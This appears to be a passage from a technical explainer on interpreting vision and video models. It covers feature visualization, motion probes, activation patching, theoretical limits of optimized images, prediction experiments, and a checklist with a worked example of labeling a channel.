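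### One still frame for a video transformer

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* applies activation maximization to V-JEPA 2 indirectly. TRIBE v2 takes activations from two of V-JEPA 2's 40 layers and predicts the brain's response at about 20,000 points on the cortex. The targets are seven visual regions: V1 to V4, which process progressively more complex patterns; the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion; the fusiform face area (FFA); and the parahippocampal place area (PPA), which responds to scenes. The procedure is:

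1. Draw random Fourier coefficients for a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, and enlarge the image to 256 by 256.
2. Treat the image as a clip of 64 identical frames. V-JEPA 2 groups frames in pairs, so the researchers run only one pair, which makes each step 32 times cheaper.
3. Compute the predicted response in the target region and in the rest of the cortex.
4. Update the coefficients to increase the target's mean response minus the mean response elsewhere, with a small penalty on large coefficients.
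5. Repeat for 3,000 steps, with five restarts for each region.

Step 4 subtracts the average prediction for the rest of the cortex because predictions for different regions tend to rise together. Suppose one image gives a prediction of 0.50 for the target and an average of 0.30 for the rest of the cortex, while another gives 0.34 and 0.05. Maximizing the target prediction alone would select the first image, but the differences are 0.20 and 0.29, so the search selects the second, which is more selective for the target.

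The highest-scoring restart for each region gave these results:

| Target | Pattern in the optimized images | Predicted response of the target | Highest response among the other six regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Dense small edges and swirls | 0.155 | V2: 0.123 |
| V2 | Similar, with slightly more junctions | 0.138 | V1: 0.158 |
| V3 | Larger patterns | 0.179 | V4: 0.251 |
| V4 | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's | 0.292 | FFA: 0.144 |
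| MT | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 | FFA: 0.152 |
| FFA | Eyes, noses and jaw outlines | 0.339 | MT: 0.189 |
| PPA | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 | V4: 0.132 |

The increase in scale from V1 to V4 matches what neuroscientists know about these regions. The same settings produced all the images, so the differences come from the targets. But the PPA images look like fields of lines, and nobody would recognize them as scenes without knowing the target.

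The image for V3 drives V4 more strongly than V3. The paper attributes this to closely related features in V-JEPA 2 and describes it as the only exception, but the image for V2 also drives V1 slightly more than V2. The objective subtracts the average response outside the target region, which discourages images that excite most of the cortex but hardly affects those that excite one neighbouring region. For example, V4 contains only 180 of the roughly 20,000 points, so a response of 0.251 there raises the average outside V3 by about 0.002.

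An alternative is to penalize particular regions. In a run for the FFA that penalized V4 and MT, MT's response fell from 0.19 to 0.05 and V4's from 0.12 to 0.11, but the FFA's own response also fell, from 0.339 to 0.289. A drop of that size might be worth accepting when optimizing for V3.

The predicted MT response was 0.490, which is 0.70 higher than the −0.21 predicted for random noise. This high value doesn't mean that MT's images are the best, because the region covers only 38 points and an image can raise their average more easily than that of a larger region.

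The optimized image for the FFA also received a predicted response four times that of a portrait photograph, which scored 0.080. A line drawing of a face scored 0.039. The fourfold difference is only a rough indication because it rests on one photograph, but it does show that the search went well beyond an ordinary face. The clearest face among the FFA images, with a distinct eye, brow, nose and mouth, didn't have the highest activation. The researchers swapped this image into their grid of results by hand, so the FFA column isn't an unselected set of five restarts.

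They recommend choosing a representative image by inspection instead of by activation. This is reasonable for illustrating the FFA, whose preference for faces is already known, but not for a region or unit with an unknown function.

### What a still frame leaves out

Surprisingly, a still image can excite a model of MT. Suppose a unit computes w · (x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are consecutive frames, so it responds only to change. If both frames are the same image u, the activation is zero whatever u shows. The gradient with respect to u is also zero, because the contributions w and −w from the two frames cancel, so gradient ascent would never change u.

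The search for MT succeeded, so TRIBE v2's prediction for this region must depend partly on static patterns. This is probably because V-JEPA 2 learned to recognize visual signs of motion, such as streaks and blur. Human MT also responds to photographs that imply motion. But the streaks can't show whether the model's MT response also depends on real motion. They have an orientation but no direction of motion, since a clip of identical frames looks the same played forwards or backwards, and they don't correspond to any particular speed.

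*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) proves a related limit for models that learn by predicting the next frame. A single frame can't carry an object's instantaneous velocity, whatever network encodes the frame, because a frame rendered at one instant looks the same whether the object is moving or at rest. The proof concerns training targets, but the same reasoning applies here.

A moving clip wouldn't automatically show that a unit detects motion. A ball moving left passes through a series of positions, and a unit that detects the ball at one of them may look like a motion detector. Position can confound other tests of motion too. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could read the direction of motion from V-JEPA with a score of 98.8 and from the image model SigLIP with a score of 97.4, because the object's starting position revealed the direction. V-JEPA had a clearer lead in telling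 whether a clip ran forwards or backwards, at 80.8 to 65.3.

Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, separate the two kinds of unit using videos of a white ball on a grey background. The ball's starting positions are spread evenly over an area larger than the screen, so in every frame it is equally likely to be at any visible position. A unit that responds only to position therefore has the same average activation in every frame, and its average covariance with the ball's speed, acceleration or any other property of its motion must be zero. A reliably non-zero covariance shows that the unit uses more than the current frame.

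With 3,000 videos, the test flagged 28.7% of the final-layer coordinates in V-JEPA 2 and none in DINOv2, which processes one frame at a time. The test doesn't identify which property of motion a coordinate represents or show that the model relies on the flagged units, and it can miss motion-sensitive units. When Li and colleagues removed the directions of the flagged sparse features from V-JEPA 2, its accuracy on a dataset of everyday hand actions fell from 68.1% to 57.8%. When they instead removed the same number of features with little relation to motion, accuracy fell more, to 54.0%.

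Running this test first would still save effort. If a unit's response depends only on the current frame, a still image is enough to visualize it, and any motion in an optimized clip would be incidental.

### Searching over motion

Optimizing a full clip takes a lot of computation. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 values, while a colour clip in V-JEPA 2's format has about 12.6 million, which is 3,072 times as many. Each step also has to process all 32 pairs of frames instead of one. The work on TRIBE v2 images postponed optimizing over time because of the computation required. The extra variables also let the search produce meaningless flicker in many more ways. A sensible first attempt would be to start with a small grey clip and scale down high temporal frequencies, as the standard method does for spatial ones.

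*Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, a survey by Karim and Wildes (2023), describes activation maximization for video only in convolutional networks. It also reports evidence that two popular video transformers encode more static than dynamic information, so class images for such models may show mostly scenery. *Leaping Into Memories*, by Stergiou and Deligiannis (2023), optimizes whole videos from noise for both transformers and convolutional networks. The method uses a real video of the target class as a guide, statistics from a second network to make the results more varied, and a temporal penalty to keep the motion continuous. These are strong priors, so some of the motion may come from the guide or the second network rather than the model being studied.

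Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, search over motion without gradients. They also use V-JEPA 2 to predict brain responses, but they optimize text prompts for image and video generators:

1. Describe an image by choosing one option for each of several attributes, such as subject, scene and lighting.
2. Generate an image from each of 20 such descriptions, and compute the target region's predicted response.
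3. Keep the best 30%, combine parts of their descriptions, and change some attributes at random. Continue until the search has tried 400 images.
4. Use the best image as the first frame, and search in the same way over motion, rhythm, camera movement and events, trying 200 two-second videos.

Fixing the first frame lets us measure what the rest of the video adds. Compared with a still clip of that frame, the optimized video raised the predicted response by 0.61 in MT but only 0.14 in the FFA, in the model's normalized units. MT gained more, as expected, which the streak images couldn't show. Some of the increase may come from new views of the subject rather than from motion. Shuffling the frames would help test this, because it would keep the views but disrupt the motion.

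In another experiment, Tang and colleagues began every video with the same two stacked discs of plasticine. Optimizing for MT produced sliding and oscillating movements, while optimizing for a region involved in social perception produced face-like features and coordinated interactions between the objects. The search therefore changed appearance as well as motion, and the video generator may have supplied some details of the face-like features.

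Tang and colleagues also tried BrainDiVE, a method that steers a diffusion model with gradients from the brain-response model. For video, it failed to produce meaningful clips, and the predicted responses were below the average for natural videos. Their prompt search avoids this failure because the generator keeps every candidate coherent. However, it can find only motions that the list of attributes can describe, so it is poorly suited to a hidden unit that responds most to something unfamiliar.

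### Activation patching on two bowling clips

*Activation patching* tests which parts of a video transformer produce a result, which optimized clips don't show. It runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's activation from the first run into the second, and measures what changes. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) applies this method to a 12-layer video transformer that classifies human actions. (MLPs are the feed-forward layers.) In one input clip, a bowling ball knocks down the pins, and in the other it goes into the gutter. The model correctly labels both clips "bowling", so any information it has about the outcome is in its internal activations rather than the label.

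The difference between the two runs' activations grew from a length of about 75 in layer 5 to more than 250 in the last layer. Chereddy then copied single components from the strike run into the gutter run and measured how much of the final difference returned:

recovery = ‖Δ_patched‖ / ‖Δ_original‖

with a negative sign if the two differences point in opposite directions. Attention layers recovered 38% to 54% and feed-forward layers 42% to 60%. The feed-forward layer recovered more than the attention layer in each of layers 4 to 9, though by only two percentage points in layer 7, and less in layer 10. Chereddy concludes that attention gathers evidence about the outcome and the feed-forward layers turn it into a concept.

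The measure counts change in any direction, so it cannot support such a specific conclusion. Suppose the original difference is (10, 0) and patching one layer changes the activations by (1, 5). The length of the change is 5.1, so the recovery is 51%, but the patch moved the activations only 10% of the way towards the strike run. The rest of the change was in an unrelated direction. The published recoveries for the 14 components add up to more than 670%, which could reflect redundancy, as Chereddy suggests, or many changes in unrelated directions. Projecting each change onto the original difference would help to distinguish the two explanations.

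The two clips also differ in more than the outcome. A simple classifier could tell the runs apart perfectly from layer 0, before the model could have computed whether the pins fell. Chereddy acknowledges that the later signal might likewise depend on details of this pair, such as the background. Patching between many strikes and many gutter balls would make that dependence less likely.

Joseph and colleagues used a broader set of videos for their intervention in V-JEPA 2. They blocked attention between nearby tokens in the layers where direction first becomes readable. The R² of the decoded direction dropped from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is much stronger evidence that particular layers compute motion, but it doesn't identify the visual pattern that any one unit detects.

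Activation maximization could also supply that missing pattern for the bowling model. The difference between the model's activations on the strike and gutter runs gives a direction, and an experimenter could optimize a clip to maximize activation along it. Falling pins in the clip would support Chereddy's interpretation, while a particular lane colour or camera angle would suggest that the difference came from the background.

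## Testing whether an optimized image explains a unit

An optimized image shows that one particular input strongly activates a unit. An explanation should also let someone predict how the unit responds to inputs they haven't tried. Mathematically, an optimized image guarantees almost nothing about those inputs. Experiments with people and with an AI judge give a better idea of how much pictures help in practice.

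### Two units with the same optimized image

Let x be the contrast of a striped pattern, from 0 (plain grey) to 1 (black and white). Two units respond to it as follows:

| Contrast | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

For both units, a perfect search for the maximum returns full-contrast stripes, with an activation of 1, and a search for the minimum returns plain grey. But at half contrast, unit A's activation is about 0.01 and unit B's is about 0.99. An experimenter who has only the two optimized images can't tell which unit they came from. The safest prediction at half contrast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.49 for either unit.

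*Don't trust your eyes* proves that this problem is general. Let f be a function from images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to activations between 0 and 1. The experimenter receives the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those activations, f_min and f_max. This is more than a real search guarantees, since it may miss the true maximum. A *decoder* is any rule, including a person's judgement, that uses this information to predict an activation for every image.

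One decoder simply predicts the midpoint for every image, and its error never exceeds (f_max − f_min)/2. The theorem is that no decoder can guarantee anything better. For every decoder and every f, there is another function f′ of the same kind, with the same four quantities, on which the decoder's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min)/2

A second theorem shows that no decoder can guarantee even the easier task of predicting whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Both results hold for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks that minimize their average error on some distribution of data, piecewise linear functions and functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, the proven lower bound on the error falls to a quarter of the range, but still no decoder can guarantee success at the easier task. The main proof uses two functions much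 like units A and B, except that their shallow sections are completely flat.

### Assumptions that would rescue the method

The optimized image can be informative if the experimenter knows more about the unit, such as a limit on how steeply its activation can change. In the table, the activation rises by 1 over a distance of 1, so its average slope is 1. If the experimenter knew that the slope never exceeded 1.5, the activation at half contrast would have to lie between 0.25 and 0.75. That rules out units A and B, whose steepest slope is 1.98. If the limit were 1, only a straight line would fit, so the experimenter could predict every activation exactly. If the limit is at least twice the average slope, the theorems apply again.

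Ordinary image classifiers have no useful limit of this kind, but networks trained to resist small adversarial changes should be closer to having one. *Don't trust your eyes* reports that in a ResNet-50 trained this way, optimized images and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation than in the ordinary version. For some units, a photograph even gave a slightly higher activation than the optimized image.

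Even linear units with the same maximizing and minimizing images can respond differently to other images. For example, two units could each read two pixels, one with weights (0.9, 0.1) and the other with weights (0.1, 0.9). Both have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black. If only the first pixel is white, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

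A regularizer solves the problem in this case. If the search maximizes w·x − ½‖x‖², where w holds the weights, the best image is x = w. The optimized images are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the exact weights. A penalty can therefore make an image more informative as well as nicer to look at, but this calculation doesn't carry over to a deep unit that combines many nonlinear steps.

The theorems are worst-case results showing that misleading units can exist, but not how many a trained network contains. They also give no reason to prefer photographs to optimized images, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ sharply nearby. Any explanation built only from extreme examples has this weakness. The remedy is to measure the unit's response to other inputs.

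### Different paths through InceptionV1

*Don't trust your eyes* also tests whether a network processes optimized images in the same way as photographs. If an optimized image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as photographs of cats. The test used InceptionV1's class neurons, whose correct labels are known:

1. Choose ten classes at random and optimize ten images for each.
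2. Record the activations of these images, and of correctly classified photographs, in every layer.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the activations for two images. Do this for photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, and optimized images paired with photographs of their class.
4. Rescale the result for each layer:

similarity = (s_optimized − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

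A similarity of 1 means that the optimized images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another. A similarity of 0 means that the optimized images resemble those photographs no more than photographs of different classes do. For example, if the correlation is 0.30 between photographs of the same class, 0.20 between photographs of different classes, and 0.22 between optimized images and photographs of their class, the similarity is 0.2.

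The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the early and middle layers, the activations for an optimized cat image therefore differed from those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph did.

This result could arise simply because the optimized images are unfamiliar, so the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets. One had ImageNet's classes but was harder for standard models, and the other had no ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class in these datasets still resembled one another much more than optimized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore too small to explain the difference.

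The paper concludes that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images, a stronger claim than its measurement supports. The correlation compares activations position by position. An image tiled with cat faces can activate the same channels as a photograph of one cat but in different places, which lowers the correlation. Averaging each channel over positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the difference comes from layout. The test also covered only ten classes, one network and one method.

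Similarity is also a flawed standard because an optimized image that shows only what matters to the unit should differ from a photograph, since it leaves out the sofa and the carpet. An image can also pass the test while showing something irrelevant. If a unit detects grass and its optimized image shows a realistic cow standing on grass, the image would pass even though the cow doesn't matter to the unit, as the researchers point out. VITAL should also score well, because it is designed to match the activations of real images. A high score by itself is therefore weak evidence that an image is correct, though a low score is a good reason to distrust it.

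### How well people predict activations

The first experiment to test whether people can use optimized images to predict hidden activations found that natural photographs were clearly more helpful. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied channels throughout InceptionV1. In the main version, participants saw nine images that strongly excite a channel and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs excites the channel. The reference images were either natural photographs or images optimized to maximize or minimize the channel's mean activation, with a diversity term to make them differ.

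The first experiment had 10 participants and 45 channels, and the second had 23 participants and 80 channels. Guessing would give 50%:

| Experiment and reference images | Correct with optimized images (%) | Correct with natural images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82 | 92 |
| Second: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72 | 91 |
| Second: only the strongest | 64 | 73 |

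If participants knew the answer in some trials and guessed in the rest, a score of 82% would mean they knew it in 64% of trials, and 92% would mean 84%. Optimized images helped, since participants in the first experiment scored close to 50% without reference images. But participants scored higher with natural images in every display that Borowski and colleagues tried. In the first experiment, they were also more confident with natural images and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

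Expertise and selective publication don't explain the gap. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Participants scored slightly higher on channels chosen for their clear optimized images than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Showing more images, or adding images that activate the channel least, tended to help. Three participants said the least activating images were important to their decisions.

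The task was easy by design. When 50,000 photographs were ranked by how strongly they activated the channel, one of the two shown was between 91st and 110th, and the other was among the 20 weakest. Two photographs with moderate activations would be harder to tell apart, so these scores are an upper bound. The results don't conflict with the theorems, because people can do well on a network's existing units without any guarantee that they'll do well on another unit.

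The comparison also favours natural images because the reference photographs and the correct answer come from the same end of the dataset's activation ranking, so they share backgrounds. A participant can match one grassy photograph to another without knowing whether the channel responds to the grass or to the cow standing on it. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network handles natural inputs. That is a fair reason to test on photographs, but the 92% figure doesn't measure the share of channels that participants understood.

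Zimmermann and colleagues tested causal understanding in *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They found no evidence that optimized images gave people a better causal understanding of activations than simpler alternatives did. This result is harder for defenders of the method to dismiss, because isolating causes is supposed to be the method's main advantage.

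In 2023, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the same kind of prediction task to more networks. *Don't trust your eyes* used that paper's data on 84 InceptionV1 units to test whether simpler units are easier to interpret. For each unit, the researchers started activation maximization from 20 top-activating photographs and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). The researchers also measured simplicity by how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, but this had no relation to the scores. They call the evidence preliminary.

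Newer methods such as VITAL produce more recognizable images, but a viewer who recognizes what an image shows may still be unable to predict the hidden unit's response, and only a prediction test measures that ability.

### Adding interventions to the examples

A recent study of sparse features adds another kind of evidence, pictures of what changes when a feature becomes weaker or stronger. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, start from the problem that two features can fire on the same part of the same photographs. One might represent the presence of a pattern and the other its density. To separate them, they edit the model's internal vectors and turn the result back into an image:

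1. Run a photograph through a vision transformer and find the patches that account for 80% of the feature's activation, taking at least four.
2. Let z be the feature's activation at a patch and w its direction. Change the patch's vector h to h + (γ − 1)zw. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it.
3. Pass the edited vectors through the rest of the transformer.
4. Convert them into an image with a separate decoder, trained to reconstruct images from such vectors.

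The photographs that most strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but many of these birds were also flying or had prominent tails. Strengthening the feature made the tail whiter, which suggested that colour was the relevant property.

Gu and colleagues tested such evidence with an AI judge, GPT-5.6-Terra, instead of people. The judge saw evidence about a feature and had to choose which of two new photographs activates it more. Each pair looked similar overall to the vision model, but one photograph activated the feature at most 15% as strongly as the other. The study covered four datasets and two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs in each of the eight combinations. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for two combinations, along with the average over all eight:

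| Evidence shown to the judge | Bird photographs, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written description | 62.8 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top photographs | 66.3 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top photographs and interventions | 68.2 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top photographs and weak ones | 73.0 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding interventions improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, whether or not the judge also saw weak photographs, which hardly activate the feature. The exception in both cases was ImageNet with DINOv3, where adding interventions to the top photographs alone lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The gains elsewhere were small. Adding interventions to the top and weak photographs raised average accuracy by 1 point, while adding weak photographs to the top ones raised it by 5. Weak photographs are therefore the better first addition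 when time is short, and collecting them requires no new method.

Written descriptions did worst, although the same AI model wrote them after seeing the top photographs. In a smaller test with all three kinds of image, the judge scored 72.9% when it saw the images and 67.1% when it saw only a description based on them. A short label evidently loses some of the information in the images. This matters for circuit diagrams because readers tend to remember the labels.

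The interventions are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited images back through the model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which they changed by editing many patch features together. Edited images, like optimized ones, should therefore be run through the model to confirm that the activation changed as intended.

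The scores aren't comparable with those from the human experiments because these pairs were much more alike. The study also didn't include any optimized images, so it can't show whether they would add more than interventions do, though its benchmark would suit that comparison well.

### Optimized images as hypotheses

Optimized images can still be useful. They can show a pattern that no photograph in the dataset isolates, and that pattern can suggest an experiment that nobody would otherwise have thought of. For instance, Ghiasi and colleagues ran an experiment with masked photographs because their optimized images had clear backgrounds, and they based their conclusion on that experiment.

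*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates the causes of a unit's activation from things that only correlate with them. The argument has some merit, because optimizing for activation does not favor objects that don't affect the unit. But regularizers and image priors add correlates too. The optimized image as a whole causes the high activation, and finding out which parts are responsible still requires changing them.

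*Don't trust your eyes* recommends using optimized images to explore rather than to confirm, which seems right. Someone with access to a network can change its optimized images while hardly affecting its accuracy, so an auditor should be especially reluctant to rely on them when someone else supplied the network.

### A checklist

The checks below are roughly ordered from those that can rule out an image before anyone interprets it to those that test a specific claim. Before starting, the experimenter should write down the proposed interpretation of the unit and its predictions.

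| Check | Result that would count against the reading |
|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the search on a network with random weights | The same pattern appears |
| 2. Restart from different noise and keep every image | The feature named in the reading appears in only some images |
| 3. Compare with natural images that excite the unit strongly, moderately and hardly at all | Strong examples lack the feature, or weak examples contain it |
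| 4. Compare the activations of other units | The optimized image activates very different units from the strong natural examples |
| 5. Make new images that have the feature without its usual companions, and the reverse | The response follows the companions |
| 6. Remove the unit's activation and measure the effect on the network | Inputs with the feature are affected no more than other inputs |

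The random-weight control repeats the search on a network with random weights, to separate what the trained network learned from what the architecture, target and regularizer produce without training. Patch grids and tiling may appear even with random weights. If a search that uses a diffusion model produces a dog for a random network, the dog came from the diffusion model. Both searches should use the same settings, except that the target may need rescaling if the random network's activations are much smaller. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is a useful alternative because it preserves their magnitudes but destroys what they compute.

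A narrower control keeps the trained layers but optimizes the image for a random direction, rather than the unit, in the same layer. If the resulting image is equally clear, the clarity of the unit's image is weak evidence that the unit is meaningful in the network.

Restarts can all produce the same pattern and still miss a second one that activates the unit. The fourth check can fail because an optimized image leaves out irrelevant background, so a low similarity is a reason to look closer but doesn't by itself refute the interpretation. The sixth check tests whether the network uses the unit, not what the unit detects. Removing a correctly labeled unit may have no effect if other units carry the same information.

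### One unit from start to finish

An imaginary channel in the middle of an image classifier has an optimized image that shows a dog's face surrounded by curly brown fur. The experimenter first guesses that the channel detects dog faces. If so, it should respond to the face of a short-haired dog and not to a curly rug.

The same search on a network with shuffled weights gives coloured speckles, with no fur or eyes. The architecture and regularizer alone therefore don't produce the pattern, so the image is worth interpreting.

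The experimenter runs the optimization ten times from different starting points. All ten images show curly fur, but only four show eyes. This counts against the interpretation that the unit responds to dog faces and suggests a second one, that it responds to curly fur, which the experimenter writes down before continuing.

*Natural images.* Of the 100 photographs with the highest activations, 85 show dogs, eight show sheep and seven show rugs or coats. Activation maps are bright on the dogs' backs as well as their heads. Some close-ups of short-haired dogs barely activate the channel. These weak examples are particularly helpful because a label based on the most common object in the top photographs would be "dogs".

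Another test compares how images activate other units. The experimenter averages each channel in an earlier layer over positions, then correlates these averages between pairs of images. The average correlation is 0.60 between two photographs that strongly activate the channel being studied, 0.20 between two random photographs, and 0.45 between an optimized image and a strongly activating photograph. On a scale where random pairs score 0 and pairs of strongly activating photographs score 1, the optimized image scores (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or about 0.63, so it probably excites the channel in much the same way as the photographs do.

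*New images.* The experimenter collects 40 new images for each combination of face and fur and records the channel's average activation:

| | Curly fur | No curly fur |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's face visible | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| No dog's face | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Curly fur raises the activation by 6.7 whether or not there is a face, and a face raises it by only 0.5. These results contradict the first reading and support the second, which may still be too narrow because every curly image so far showed real or artificial fur in natural colours. Blue knitted fabric with a similar texture gives an activation of 7.2, while smooth brown fabric gives 1.1. The channel evidently responds to curly texture, whatever its colour or material.

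The experimenter then tests this interpretation on ordinary photographs, rather than on images that produce extreme activations. A colleague who has seen only the words "curly texture" looks at 200 random pairs of photographs and predicts which one in each pair excites the channel more. The colleague is right for 142 pairs, or 71%, which is well above chance but leaves much of the channel's ordinary behaviour unexplained.

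Ablating the channel by replacing its activation with its average over the dataset lowers accuracy on poodles from 78% to 69% and on boxers, which have short hair, from 81% to 80%. Ablating each of 20 other channels with similar average activations lowers accuracy on poodles by 1 point on average, and never by more than 3. The network therefore seems to use this channel to recognize poodles.

The experimenter can now label the channel "curly texture, used in recognizing poodles", and should record the 71% beside the label. In a circuit diagram, the new label would change how we interpret every connection into and out of the channel. A positive weight from a detector of small curves makes sense if the channel detects curly texture, but someone who still thought it detected dog faces would have tried to explain the curves as eyes.
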